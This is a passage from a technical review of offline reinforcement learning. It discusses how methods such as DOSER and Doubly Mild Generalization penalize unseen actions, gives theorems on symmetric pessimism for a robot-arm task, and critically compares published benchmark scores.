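The target for a harmful action is always a valid lower bound, but the network's estimate may not reach it, because the term has a small weight (between 0.00001 and 1 in the tests) and competes with the rest of the loss. An action barely over the threshold also has the same target as one at the far end of the range, so the penalty does not grow with distance from the data.

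The target for a beneficial action can be too high even if every prediction is right, because the rule ignores immediate rewards. Suppose the best sampled action has a reward of 1 and leads to a state with value 50, so at $\gamma=0.99$ the action's value is 50.5. An unseen action has a reward of −4 and leads to a state with value 51, so its true value is about 46.5. DOSER classes the unseen action as beneficial and, with $\eta=1$, sets its target at 51.5.

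DOSER averaged 93.2 on nine locomotion datasets over four runs, and A2PR, the best earlier method in the comparison, averaged 93.0. The table lists IQL's average as 83.3, but its nine scores average 77.0. On two datasets in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen, DOSER scored 87.8 ± 14.7 and 79.3 ± 8.9, while the best previous scores were 73.9 and 81.3.

The ablation suggests that most of the method's performance comes from the detector. A version that penalised all unseen actions alike averaged 91.6. Sparing the beneficial ones raised this to 92.1, and adding the bonus raised it to 93.2. Uniform penalties therefore lose only 1.6 points, which Wang and colleagues call noticeable, and on several datasets the difference is within the spread between runs. Large bonuses led to overestimation.

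### The pattern of the penalties

Doubly Mild Generalization and DOSER are both based on the view that too much caution hurts. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (July 2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that for new tasks, the amount of caution matters less than its pattern. They study policies trained on some versions of a task and then tested on others without further training.

The main example is a two-jointed robot arm that has to bring its hand to the centre of a circle. The shoulder sits on the circle, at one of four positions 90 degrees apart during training and at any angle during testing. Rotating the whole scene does not change which joint torques are best or their value. A policy that learns this symmetry from the four positions will work at every other angle.

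Subtracting 50 from the value of every action does not change which action ranks highest. Weltevrede and colleagues prove a similar result for angles not seen in training. They train an infinitely wide network to reproduce a given set of pessimistic values, which are at or below the true values for every action in every training state. If the pessimistic values are the same in all four training positions, and the best action's value exceeds the others by a large enough margin, the policy is optimal at the test angles with high probability, however large the underestimate.

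A second theorem shows the reverse. In some tasks, slightly pessimistic values that break the symmetry lead to a policy that does well in training but fails in testing, while much more pessimistic values that keep the symmetry lead to one that succeeds in both.

They then trained ordinary finite networks on symmetric and asymmetric values for the robot arm, with 50 runs per setting. With symmetric values, returns at new angles stayed close to optimal once the underestimate passed a certain size, even when the underestimate was ten times the largest possible return. Returns with asymmetric values were never higher, and they fell as the underestimate grew.

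With distance penalties, uneven data can lead the network to learn a false difference, even from a lower bound that is correct everywhere. If the dataset contains many actions for one shoulder position and few for another, the penalties differ between the two positions, although the true values are the same. One remedy is to use the symmetry and measure distance to the nearest rotated copy of a recorded pair. Rotation leaves $Q^*$ unchanged, so the lower envelope built on these distances is still valid, and it is the same in every position.

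Weltevrede and colleagues instead rotate the recorded states and add a loss that trains the policy to choose the same action before and after the rotation. In tests with the offline algorithms IQL and CQL on the robot arm, this improved performance at new angles more than the usual practice of adding rotated copies to the training data.

The claim in the paper's title, that structure matters more than amount, holds only under the condition on the margin. Distance penalties often violate this condition because they lower the values of unseen actions more than those of recorded ones. With the full Lipschitz weight, an unseen action can never be valued above a recorded action in the same state if that recorded action is its nearest record. If the best action is missing from the data in all four positions, the policy will be wrong in all of them even if the penalties are perfectly symmetric.

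### Comparing scores and checking values

The table lists published scores, averaged where a study reports scores on several datasets. The nine locomotion datasets are the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets for three simulated robots.

| Method | Year | Nine locomotion datasets | Hopper, medium-replay | Six AntMaze datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, as listed by Li and colleagues | 2021 | 76.9 | 94.7 ± 8.6 | 64.8 |
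| DOGE | 2022 | 81.0 | 76.2 ± 17.7 | 67.2 |
| PRDC | 2023 | 90.1 | 100.1 ± 1.6 | 75.9 |
| Doubly Mild Generalization | 2024 | 89.6 | 101.9 ± 1.4 | 73.2 |
| Geo-IQL | 2026 | – | 98.9 ± 5.3 | – |
| DOSER | 2026 | 93.2 | 104.4 ± 0.6 | – |

DOGE's locomotion scores were competitive in 2022 but are well below those of the later methods. Four methods now score near or above the expert score of 100 on the Hopper dataset, so results there do little to distinguish them.

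Nobody ran these methods side by side to produce these figures. Ran and colleagues copied most of their baseline scores from Li and colleagues, who had taken most of their locomotion scores from the original IQL paper, so a number that appears in three papers may come from a single set of runs. Scores for the same method can differ widely between separate runs. CQL averages 49.6 on the AntMaze datasets in Li and colleagues' table and 36.3 in Mao and colleagues' table, a bigger gap than that between DOGE and PRDC.

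These scores don't show whether a method's value estimates are lower bounds, because a policy can do well with inflated values as long as the best action still ranks first. The main experiments for DOGE and DOSER report returns. Those for Doubly Mild Generalization plot learned values next to returns on the benchmark's own scale, but omit the discounted returns needed to compare them. Weltevrede and colleagues start from values that are deliberately too low.

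Ran and colleagues compared estimates with actual returns, but only as averages over ten starting states. An average can be too low even when some of the estimates are too high. If eight of the ten estimates are 5 too low and two are 10 too high, the average is 2 too low, yet the lower bound fails in two states. The test also used only the current policy's own actions, which PRDC keeps close to recorded ones. It therefore provides little evidence about distant actions, where a distance penalty would need to be shown to work.
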